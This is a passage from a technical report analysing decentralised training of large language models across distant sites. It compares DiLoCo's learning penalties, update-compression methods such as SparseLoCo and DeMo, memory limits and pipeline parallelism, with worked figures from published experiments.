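| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
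| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

The gap with eight replicas falls from 3.9 per cent to 1.1 per cent as the model grows, and from 2.4 billion parameters upwards two replicas do slightly better than data parallelism. This advantage comes from DiLoCo's outer momentum step rather than from spreading the run over two sites. DiLoCo with a single replica, which has nothing to merge, also beats data parallelism at every size, and the owner of a single cluster could use it. Two replicas have no advantage over this stronger baseline, as both have a loss of 2.086 at 10 billion parameters.

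Developers often overtrain their models, so Charles and colleagues also tried 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, with up to four replicas. The pattern hardly changed. But closing a given gap probably takes more training when a model is overtrained, because such a model gains little from more text, and an owner who wants to keep it small has no other way to close the gap.

Loss may also understate the damage. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. After pretraining, the first and longest stage, the loss was competitive with that of data parallelism. After the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, the DiLoCo version scored worse on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Using data parallelism for those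 later stages did not repair the damage. Acker and colleagues conclude that local training had changed the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not undo.

This is a single result from a very small model, and larger models may behave differently. In tests of common-sense reasoning and school science, Charles and colleagues saw no comparable deficit, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports equal scores with eight replicas at up to 9 billion parameters. But Charles and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, and the deficit that Acker and colleagues describe appeared only later. Until someone repeats the nanochat experiment with a large model, penalties calculated from loss alone could be too low.

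### More local steps and larger batches

Charles and colleagues varied H, the number of training steps between synchronisations, from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results. Among the larger values, loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models, and they conclude that large models can synchronise quite rarely.

Horoi and colleagues trained their 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas, varying the number of local steps between synchronisations and retuning the settings each time. The loss was 2.950 with 30 local steps, 2.957 with 60, 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240. Judging by how fast loss fell with computation in the same experiments, the compute-equivalent penalty rises from about 1.7 at 30 steps to 2.8 at 240, while traffic falls to an eighth. The last doubling, from 120 to 240 steps, multiplies the penalty by about 1.3.

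That limits how far H can usefully be raised. In the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter model on connections of 5 gigabits per second, going from 100 to 300 local steps raises utilisation from 71 to 88 per cent, which shortens the run by a factor of 1.24. The lost learning would outweigh the time saved if the large model responded to H as the small one did, but not if large models lose as little learning as Charles and colleagues believe.

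*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* concludes that larger models tolerate long intervals between synchronisations less well, the opposite of what Charles and colleagues found. The longest interval it tested, 1,000 local steps, made little difference at 160 million parameters but did noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two findings may be compatible, since Charles and colleagues stopped at 300 steps. Nobody has published a comparison for models anywhere near the size of the largest current ones.

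DiLoCo also changes how large a batch is worth using. The gradient computed from a batch is an estimate, and a larger batch makes it less noisy. Beyond the critical batch size, Bc, the estimate is already accurate enough that extra text per step adds little. In a common approximation from 2018, by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, a run with batches of B tokens takes (1 + Bc/B) times the minimum number of steps and (1 + B/Bc) times the minimum amount of text. At the critical batch size, both are twice the minimum. At four times that size, the run takes 1.25 times the minimum number of steps but five times the minimum amount of text. These diminishing returns limit how many chips can usefully work in parallel.

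In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, results with data parallelism worsened quickly as batches grew, while results with DiLoCo worsened slowly or improved. According to their fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 times as large with eight DiLoCo replicas as with data parallelism. Larger batches mean fewer steps and, for a given H, fewer exchanges between sites. They also let the owner use more chips at once, so a run across distant sites need not take longer than one on a single cluster, even if it requires more computation.

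Single clusters can also gain part of this advantage. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, still uses data efficiently when batches are far larger than the critical batch size at which AdamW becomes wasteful.

### Converting lost learning into computation

Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to the losses of all their DiLoCo runs up to 2.4 billion parameters:

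L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. With M replicas, the loss is M^0.0116 times what one replica would reach, which comes to 2.4 per cent more for eight. To make up for it, the owner can train a model k times larger, where k satisfies

k^0.0985 = M^0.0116, so k = M^0.118

By the 20-token rule, computation grows as N², so the compute-equivalent penalty is

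k² = M^0.24

The penalty is 1.6 for eight replicas, 3 for 100 and nearly 9 for 10,000. By the loss formula, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only 3.4 per cent, so making up for a loss 1 per cent too high takes about 22 per cent more computation. The resulting model is also bigger, by 28 per cent in the case of eight replicas, so it costs more to run.

Epoch AI derived its penalty of 1.5 for eight replicas from the same experiments and extends it, "naively", to 6 for 10,000. The two sets of numbers differ less than they seem to, because a small disagreement at eight replicas, where there are measurements, compounds into a large one at 10,000, where there are none. Going from 1 to 10,000 replicas means multiplying by eight about 4.4 times, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6, while 1.63 to the same power is nearly 9.

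The formula's baseline is DiLoCo with one replica, which performs slightly better than data parallelism. At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured penalty for eight replicas is about 1.25 against data parallelism and 1.35 against one-replica DiLoCo. Both are below the joint formula's 1.6 because the formula assumes the same penalty for every model size, and so averages over models whose penalties differed considerably. Against data parallelism, the eight-replica penalty was about 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.4 at 550 million.

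### Whether the penalty disappears in large models

Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate formula for each number of replicas, with more optimistic results. For a model with N parameters, the loss is 18.129 × N^−0.0953 with data parallelism and 19.762 × N^−0.0992 with four DiLoCo replicas. The four-replica loss is higher for small models but falls faster as N grows. DiLoCo should reach a lower loss than data parallelism above about 2.5 billion parameters with two replicas, 4 billion with four and 10 billion with eight. If so, a frontier model could be trained at eight sites with no loss of learning.

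The largest runs contradict this prediction for four replicas. At 10 billion parameters, the formulas predict that DiLoCo should be 0.35 per cent better than data parallelism, but it was 0.29 per cent worse. The gap had also stopped closing, measuring 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 4 billion and 0.29 at 10 billion.

The researchers did not tune the two largest models individually, so poor settings might explain why the four-replica run did not match data parallelism. The choice of settings can change the loss by more than that gap. At 10 billion parameters, single-replica DiLoCo had a loss of 2.103 with settings predicted by one method and 2.086 with settings predicted by another, a difference of 0.8 per cent.

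The formulas themselves are a more likely cause. Extended further, they imply that above about 26 billion parameters, eight replicas that rarely synchronise learn more than one replica with the same outer step. Nothing in the algorithm would explain such a benefit, and two straight lines with slightly different slopes always cross somewhere. Charles and colleagues fitted the separate formulas to the smaller models and used them to predict the losses at 2.4 billion parameters. The predictions were off by 1.2 per cent on average, about four times the gap in dispute.

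The measured penalty for four replicas is small. The gap is equivalent to about 6 per cent more computation at 2.4 billion parameters and about 9 per cent at 10 billion, because loss falls more slowly with computation at the larger size. The joint formula gives 39 per cent, so it overstates the penalty for using a few sites to train models of this size. The separate formulas wrongly predict that the penalty will vanish.

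### More than sixteen replicas

Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 replicas and the M^0.24 rule both rest on runs with at most eight replicas. Horoi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million parameters with up to 64 replicas, using 30 local steps between synchronisations and the same amount of text in each run. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.633. The measured penalties in the table come from comparing the losses with how much data parallelism's loss fell as the model grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters.

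| Replicas | Loss | Gap | Measured penalty | Penalty from M^0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.639 | 0.2% | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.653 | 0.8% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.675 | 1.6% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 2.706 | 2.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.767 | 5.1% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 2.863 | 8.7% | 7.1 | 2.7 |

The rule works well for up to 16 replicas, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 for eight replicas is almost exactly right. Beyond 16, the penalty rises much faster than the rule predicts. With 128 replicas of the 178-million-parameter model, the gap reached 16.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent under the joint formula.

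Belilovsky and colleagues obtained a similar result without a formula. A 512-million-parameter model trained with AdamW on 64 replicas reached a loss of 2.881. A 178-million-parameter model trained with data parallelism reached 2.880 using about an eighth of the computation.

Some of this steep rise comes from how the experiments divided the text. Both groups kept the total batch fixed as they added replicas, whereas Charles and colleagues chose the best batch for each number of replicas. With 64 replicas, each copy of the 178-million-parameter model processed only about 8,000 tokens per step, or four passages of text. A frontier run that split batches of 16 million tokens across 64 sites would process 250,000 tokens per step at each site, making each site's gradient much less noisy.

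The penalty also depends on tuning. *LACCO* (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model and left most settings unchanged as it added replicas. DiLoCo's loss rose by 6.9 per cent between 2 and 16 replicas, compared with 4.3 per cent for the somewhat larger model that Horoi and colleagues tuned. With 64 replicas, Belilovsky and colleagues lowered the loss from 2.884 to 2.849 just by making AdamW average past squared gradients over more steps. This reduced the penalty from between 8 and 9 to about 6.

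With 10,000 replicas, it is hard to avoid giving each one a small batch. Even a total batch of 60 million tokens, the top of the range that developers use, would give each replica only 6,000 tokens per step, fewer than each of the 64 small models received. Unless the algorithm improves, a penalty of 6 or 9 therefore looks too low for a network in which thousands of volunteers each train a full copy of the model. This problem matters little to an owner with two to eight large sites.

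The algorithm is improving, mostly through changes to the inner optimiser. *MuLoCo* replaces AdamW with Muon, whose updates are more consistent across replicas, and reports better models at every size tested. At 15 billion parameters, a model trained with 16 replicas nearly matched one trained with a single replica.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested two more optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, which spread the noise in each update more evenly across all directions. They trained a 512-million-parameter model on 96 replicas with each optimiser and compared the result with data parallelism using the same optimiser. The gap was 12 per cent with AdamW, 7.7 per cent with Muon, 4.4 per cent with SOAP and 2.1 per cent with SPlus.

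These percentages make SPlus look better than it is, because it is also one of the weaker optimisers for a single cluster. A single cluster could use SOAP and reach a loss of 2.563. Against that baseline, and choosing the better of SOAP and SPlus for each number of replicas, the compute-equivalent penalty is about 1.15 for 8 replicas, 2.0 for 64 and 2.4 for 96. A comparison with AdamW, the standard optimiser, would show no penalty at 64 replicas, because SPlus reached 2.646 there, the same loss as data parallelism with AdamW. Both SOAP and SPlus need more memory than Muon, and the extra memory is easier to provide at a large datacentre than on a volunteer's computer.

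## Compressing the updates that sites exchange

Besides synchronising less often, sites can make each message smaller. Under the earlier formula for original DiLoCo, sending a quarter as many bits per parameter raises 50 per cent utilisation to 80 per cent on the same connection.

### Fewer bits per number, and fewer numbers

Quantisation means storing each number with fewer bits. DiLoCo replicas normally exchange their differences as 32-bit numbers. Douillard and colleagues instead use 4 bits per number, one for the sign and three for the size. Three bits allow at most eight sizes, each double the one before. To keep training stable, the receiving sites convert the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them.

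Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers and treating the rest as zero. The usual rule, called top-k, keeps the k numbers furthest from zero. The sender must also give the position of each number it keeps, which can take more space than the number itself. In a block of 4,096 numbers, a position takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096.

Both methods discard information. With error feedback, a site saves the part of each update that it did not send and adds it to the next one, so small changes in a consistent direction build up until they are large enough to send. Seide and colleagues applied it to speech-recognition models in 2014, using 1-bit gradients. In 2019, Basu and colleagues combined it with local steps, quantisation and sparsification, but used simpler optimisers than language models need.

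### SparseLoCo

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) adapted this combination to language models. Its method, SparseLoCo, changes only what happens after the local steps.

1. Each site computes its difference from the shared weights, Δ, as in DiLoCo.
2. It shrinks its saved remainder, e, slightly and adds the new difference: e ← βe + Δ. The factor β is usually 0.95.
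3. It divides e into blocks of 4,096 numbers, picks the k furthest from zero in each block and rounds them to 2 bits: Δ̂ = Q(Top-k(e)), where Q is the rounding. It sends these numbers and their positions.
4. It subtracts what it sent from the remainder: e ← e − Δ̂. Rounding errors therefore stay in e along with the unsent numbers.
5. The sites average their messages and update the shared weights: θ ← θ − α × (average of Δ̂), where α is the outer learning rate.

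Suppose a block has only four numbers and the site may send one per round. The differences in the first round are 0.10, 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01. Ignoring the rounding, the site sends 0.10 and saves the other three. If the next round produces the same differences, the totals are 0.10, 0.117, −0.059 and 0.020, so the site sends the second number, which includes most of the 0.06 it held back in the first round.

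SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, because the saved remainder carries past differences forward in much the same way. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight replicas and 15 local steps. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. The loss was 2.761 when they kept a momentum record at each site but deleted the largest 25 per cent of its entries after every merge, much as SparseLoCo removes entries from the remainder when it sends them.

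Adding top-k compression to DiLoCo while keeping the usual momentum worked badly, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that sites have sent, until those entries dominate the updates.

### A 72-billion-parameter update in 2 gigabytes

Volunteers used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, they sent 64 of every 4,096 values, each as 2 bits plus a 12-bit position:

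64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

896 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

32 / 0.21875 ≈ 146

At 0.21875 bits per parameter, the whole update for 72 billion parameters is 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second takes 158 seconds. At 32 bits per parameter, the same update would be 288 gigabytes and would take 6.4 hours to upload.

The factor of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers. It is 73 against 16-bit numbers and 18 against the 4-bit numbers that Streaming DiLoCo uses.

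Positions make up six-sevenths of each message. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the update to about 1.3 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues found that coding the positions this compactly added too much overhead. Sarfi and colleagues report a scheme that comes within 0.6 bits of the theoretical minimum in the cases they tried and adds negligible time.

Compression shrinks downloads much less than uploads. Sites that send full updates can add them together along the way, so the amount each one receives hardly depends on how many take part. Sparse messages from different sites contain different positions, and in the Covenant system every participant downloads every other participant's message. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 messages totalling 37 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. With four sites, each would download only three.

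Lidin and colleagues report a much shorter exchange, averaging 70 seconds, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The upload alone should take 143 seconds. The reported time is too short for messages of this size unless participants transferred some of the data during the 20 minutes of computing in each round. A ten-minute download would reduce utilisation from the reported 94.5 per cent to about 67 per cent.

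### What compression costs in learning

Moderate quantisation does not seem to reduce model quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas and found that it performed as well when they cut the exchanged numbers from 32 bits to 4. They then trained a billion-parameter model with 4-bit updates. Its loss was 2.66 after 25 billion tokens, compared with 2.67 for data parallelism, and both methods reached 2.45 after 250 billion. Total traffic was 400 times lower than with data parallelism, because the local steps reduced it by a factor of 100 and the smaller numbers by a further factor of 4.

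With error feedback, Sarfi and colleagues' 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70 whether they sent the selected values at 2 bits or at 32. At 1 bit, training collapsed and the loss was 4.79. They add that *MuLoCo*, the version of DiLoCo with Muon as its inner optimiser, needs extra memory to store the unsent remainder when it uses 2 bits, whereas SparseLoCo already stores the remainder in place of momentum.

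The evidence on sparsification, which sets some of the values in an update to zero, is mixed. In the 500-million-parameter tests by Douillard and colleagues, it was significantly worse than using fewer bits, even when they kept the largest values. Sarfi and colleagues got much better results after replacing outer momentum with error feedback. The table shows their comparison at 512 million parameters, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. Density is the share of values sent at each synchronisation, and traffic is the total each replica sends during the run. The penalties are approximate and are based on the relation between loss and computation in Horoi and colleagues' experiments with a model of the same size.

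| Method | Local steps | Density | Loss | Traffic sent | Compute-equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 1 | 100% | 2.69 | 2,494 GB | 1 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 15 | 100% | 2.76 | 84 GB | 1.8 |
| DeMo, 8-bit | 1 | 3.12% | 2.86 | 98 GB | 4 |
| DeMo, 8-bit | 1 | 0.78% | 2.83 | 24 GB | 3 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.8 GB | 1.1 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 15 | 0.78% | 2.79 | 0.9 GB | 2.3 |

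At 3.12 per cent density, SparseLoCo sends about a thirtieth as much data as DiLoCo and reaches a lower loss. Reducing the density to 0.78 per cent cuts traffic by another two-thirds but roughly doubles the penalty. Raising the density too far also hurts, and at 25 per cent the loss rises to 2.77. Sites that send nearly everything have little left in the saved remainder, so they lose the benefit of momentum.

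The choice of values matters as well. With 3.12 per cent density, picking values at random gave a loss of 2.98 instead of 2.70.

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), the other sparse method in the table, synchronises at every step. Each site keeps its own momentum record, which also stores the changes it has not yet sent. The site divides this record into blocks, uses a cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, and sends only the strongest patterns. Each pattern changes every weight in its block a little, so the updates spread more evenly than with plain top-k.

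Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the larger model, sending 16 patterns per block of 4,096 reduced each replica's upload from 2,417 to 55 megabytes per step. The model trained with DeMo scored 47 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, compared with 43 per cent for data parallelism with AdamW. But the AdamW baseline used mostly recommended settings. When AdamW's settings were tuned much more thoroughly at 300 million parameters, DeMo learned less than AdamW in the same number of steps.

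DeMo also did worse in the comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, though the true gap may be smaller than they measured. Their DeMo runs got worse when they sent more data, while Peng and colleagues found the opposite, so Sarfi and colleagues may have used poor settings for DeMo.

Peng and colleagues also tried PowerSGD, which approximates each gradient matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices and sends only those two. At about 26-fold compression, it performed similarly to DiLoCo and slightly worse than DeMo. Compressing further, with even thinner matrices, substantially hurt performance.

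*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) finds that any single compression method can shrink updates at most about 64-fold, relative to 16-bit data parallelism, without harming learning. SparseLoCo's best setting in the table compresses each message about 60-fold relative to 16-bit values. The same paper gives a loss gap of at most 1 per cent for 8-bit quantisation and 1 to 5 per cent for top-k at higher compression. It also finds that 64-fold compression falls short by roughly a factor of ten on connections of about 200 megabits per second, so sites must also take at least ten local steps between synchronisations.

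Top-k sends a fixed share of the values, but *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proposes a different rule for reinforcement learning. Chips often compute with weights rounded to 16 bits, so a very small change may leave the rounded weight the same. Sites therefore send only the changes that would alter a rounded weight and save the others until they have grown large enough to do so.

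### Combining compression with rare synchronisation

Savings from quantisation and from local steps multiply, as the 400-fold reduction in the billion-parameter run shows. Sending the model in fragments also works well with compression. Sarfi and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo in three fragments and reached the same loss as without fragments, with a third of the peak traffic.

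Sparsification and rare synchronisation interfere with each other. The table shows results for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The last row comes from a run on twice as much text, so its losses are not comparable with those in the other rows. The final column uses the same density as Covenant-72B.

| Local steps | Merges during the run | DiLoCo loss | Best SparseLoCo loss | Density at best loss | Loss at 1.56% density |
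|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 163 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3.12% | 2.74 |
| 50 | 49 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 12.5% | 2.89 |
| 100 | 24 | 2.87 | 2.82 | 25% | 3.02 |
| 250 | 20 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 50% | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo outperforms DiLoCo at every interval if the sites choose the density well, but the best density rises with the number of local steps between exchanges. At a density of 1.56 per cent, SparseLoCo does better than DiLoCo when both use 15 local steps, clearly worse at 50 and far worse at 100. If the sites use the best density for each interval, going from 15 to 100 local steps saves little or no traffic, because they send fewer messages but each contains about eight times as many values.

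For a given amount of traffic, frequent, very sparse messages work better than less frequent, fuller ones. Sending 0.78 per cent of the values every 15 steps gave a loss of 2.79. Sending 6.25 per cent every 100 steps gave a higher loss of 2.94 for a similar amount of traffic.

Sarfi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the length of the interval between merges. More local steps draw on more text and change a wider set of weights, so a sparse message leaves out more of the change. The small number of merges may matter just as much. A site that sends 1.56 per cent of its values each time needs 64 merges to send every value once, and the run with 100 local steps had only 24. In all four rows, a site using the best density sent each value about 5 to 10 times on average during the run (the number of merges multiplied by the density).

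If the number of merges matters, rather than the interval between them, long training runs can use much sparser messages than these short experiments suggest. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in batches of roughly 8 million, so with 30 local steps per merge it had about 4,600 merges. At 1.56 per cent density, a site taking part throughout would send each value about 70 times. If the interval is the cause, Covenant's settings may have raised its loss noticeably. In the small model, the loss at that density was 1.9 per cent above data parallelism's 2.69 with 15 local steps, and 7.4 per cent above it with 50.

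Even with compression, training with many replicas results in a higher loss than data parallelism. With 32 replicas and 50 local steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism.

The learning penalty appears to be smaller for larger models. With 16 replicas, 50 local steps and 6.25 per cent density, SparseLoCo's loss was 4.8 per cent above that of data parallelism at 512 million parameters, but only 0.9 per cent above at 2 billion. SparseLoCo also nearly matched data parallelism, with a loss of 2.741 against 2.739, in a model that uses 273 million of its 645 million parameters for each token. That result is encouraging for such models, which need the fastest connections for their size, but it comes from one small model at 3.12 per cent density. The 2-billion-parameter model is the largest on which Sarfi and colleagues compared SparseLoCo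 with data parallelism. They consider an equivalent test at 72 billion impractically expensive, so the learning penalty of Covenant's 146-fold compression remains unmeasured.

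## Models too large for one site

Every DiLoCo replica trains alone between synchronisations, so each site needs a complete copy of the model. Compressing the updates makes the messages smaller but doesn't shrink the model. An owner whose sites are too small for the full model can train a smaller one on more text or split the model between sites.

### What a site must hold in memory

A site must store the complete model and everything needed to update it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) considers this infeasible for individual volunteers. The table shows how the 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier usually break down and what the original DiLoCo adds.

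| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| AdamW's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Last shared weights and outer momentum (DiLoCo only) | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 24 | 1,680 GB |

The total fills 21 H100 chips, before counting the activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. A site can divide everything among its chips. Streaming DiLoCo moves most of the last item off the chips, which brings the count back to about 16 bytes per parameter. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need no less memory, since the site must still store all of them. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 10.7 terabytes. These totals also matter for proposed reporting limits based on memory.

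Engineers can also use offloading, which keeps part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory and fetches it when needed. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared offloading with splitting the model, using 16 chips on 500-megabit connections. Offloading was faster with layers 4,096 numbers wide, taking 34 minutes per batch against 44 for splitting, but slower with layers 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3, taking 273 minutes against 168.

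### Training a smaller model on more text

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their Chinchilla experiments predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters and too little text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 and estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

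For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Halving the parameters raises the parameter term to 0.104. To reach the same loss, the data term has to fall to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much text. Computation is 6ND, so it rises by a factor of 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models, all with the same predicted loss.

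| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | Compute-equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1,120 GB | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 560 GB | 1.3 |
| 28 billion | 5.8 trillion | 208 | 448 GB | 1.7 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 320 GB | 3.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 280 GB | 5.2 |

Halving the memory takes little extra compute, but further reductions soon require much more. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula's first term alone exceeds the target, so no amount of text can compensate. Text may run out before the model gets that small. The public web collection FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which is less than the 20-billion-parameter model needs. The larger penalties are also less certain, because Hoffmann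 and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens each.

Developers who overtrain on purpose can recover the extra training compute once the model is in use. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 35 billion parameters saves 70 billion FLOP on every token compared with one twice its size. Its extra training takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the developer recovers after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens, so overtraining is worthwhile for a popular model.

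The penalty for small sites therefore depends on how the developer would have trained on a single cluster. A developer who planned to use 1,900 tokens per parameter, as Meta did for Llama 3 8B, loses nothing if the sites can hold that model. One who planned 104 tokens per parameter but has to use 208 faces a penalty of about 1.3 rather than 1.7. The full penalty applies to a developer who wants the most capable model for a given amount of computation and does not expect to run it much. This penalty is in addition to any loss from synchronising rarely.

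### Splitting the model between sites

To train the larger model, the owner has to split it, and pipeline parallelism is the most practical way to do that over slow links. Ryabinin and colleagues calculate that at 500 megabits per second, tensor parallelism would become practical only for layers more than 65,000 numbers wide, over five times the width of GPT-3's.

In a pipeline across two sites, one site holds the first half of the layers and the other holds the rest. The first site runs a passage through its layers and sends the second the resulting activations, a list of d numbers per token, where d is the model's width. The second site finishes the forward pass, computes the error, works backwards through its layers and returns a gradient the same size as the activations. If the sites send these numbers intact and update their weights together, they compute the same gradient as a single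 cluster, so splitting the model slows training but doesn't reduce what the model learns from the same data.

The traffic can be heavy. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so with batches of 16 million tokens and 2 bytes per number, 524 gigabytes cross the boundary in each direction at every step. Finishing a step in 5.5 seconds, as in the earlier example, requires about 760 gigabits per second each way. Local steps cannot reduce this traffic, because every passage has to cross every boundary.

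Pipelines also have idle gaps, known as bubbles. The last site has nothing to do until the first passage reaches it, and the first site runs out of work before the others finish. Suppose k sites take equal time and split each batch into m portions. If transfers take no time, the idle share is

(k − 1) / (m + k − 1)

With four sites and four portions, the chips are idle 43 per cent of the time, falling to 9 per cent with 32 portions. Memory limits the number of portions, because a site normally keeps each portion's activations until its gradient comes back.

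Network delay lengthens the idle gaps unless each site has other portions waiting. When Ryabinin and colleagues added an average network delay of 100 milliseconds while training a model with a width of 4,096, GPipe, a standard pipeline program, slowed from 40 to 109 minutes per batch. Their own system, SWARM, slowed only from 44 to 48 minutes. It sends each portion to whichever machine is available and keeps a queue of portions at each machine.

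### Why wider models wait less

Ryabinin and colleagues argue that pipelines become more efficient as models grow, which they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes operations proportional to n³, but the result contains only n² numbers to send.

For a language model, a layer of width d has roughly 12d² parameters, so training it on one token takes about 72d² FLOP. If a site holds s layers, it does 72sd² FLOP per token for every 2d numbers that cross a boundary, one list forward and one back. That gives

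72sd² / 2d = 36sd FLOP per number

Doubling the width or the number of layers at each site halves the bandwidth needed for each unit of computation.

To test the idea, Ryabinin and colleagues put one layer on each of 12 servers with an Nvidia V100 chip and a 500-megabit connection. The table shows the share of time the chips were busy.

| Round-trip delay | Width 768 | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 |
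|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 32% | 82% |
| 50 ms | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| 100 ms | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 200 ms | 2% | 10% | 49% |

The widest model kept most of its speed even at 100 milliseconds, a typical delay between continents. But the V100 is an old chip, and faster chips finish their work sooner and wait longer. In a larger test with a standard model, a pipeline of 400 slow T4 chips reached 46 per cent of the speed it would have had on a perfect network, and one of 56 faster A100 chips reached 32 per cent. When groups of layers shared weights, which increases the computing done between transfers, the figures rose to 92 and 66 per cent.

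*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) gives a slowdown of about twofold for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 200-megabit connections. That is close to the T4 result but smaller than the slowdown of the A100 pipeline, which ran three times slower than its ideal. The essay argues for decentralised training and appears on the website of Pluralis, a company that develops it.

The square-cube law also doesn't account for how quickly the owner wants to finish. A larger model needs less bandwidth per unit of computation, but by the 20-token rule, a model ten times larger has to process ten times as many tokens in the same time. If its depth and width grow together, each token's list of numbers is about 2.2 times longer, so the traffic at each boundary grows about 22-fold. The bandwidth that DiLoCo needs would grow about 50-fold under Epoch AI's assumptions. Pipelines therefore scale better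 than DiLoCo, but a frontier run still needs faster connections than a small one.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model for about four weeks on 400 T4 chips, using 8-bit activations and gradients. Its learning curve was similar to that of a run using ordinary data parallelism on 128 A100s.

### Compressing what crosses the boundary

Activations are harder to compress than the updates that replicas exchange. An error in one site's update affects only that site's contribution to an average, while an error in an activation passes through every later layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. When they compressed activations 100-fold with top-k or low-rank approximation, training failed to converge. It also failed with quantisation, a milder compression that can shrink 16-bit numbers at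 most 16-fold.

Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, avoid these errors by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the list of d numbers that crosses the boundary. Their method, part of what Pluralis calls Protocol Models, forces every layer to write its output in the same k directions, with k much smaller than d. The total then varies in only k directions, apart from a fixed part, x₀, that the receiving site can work out from the tokens and their positions. If x is the list for one token and U is a d × k matrix describing the shared directions, the sites do the following:

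- The sender computes y = (x − x₀)U and sends these k numbers.
- The receiver recovers x = yUᵀ + x₀ exactly.

With d = 4,096 and k = 40, the message shrinks about 100-fold. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, that would lower the required bandwidth from 760 to about 7.6 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with 100 local steps needs about 9.5 gigabits per second to train the same model at 50 per cent utilisation, so the two approaches would need similar bandwidth.

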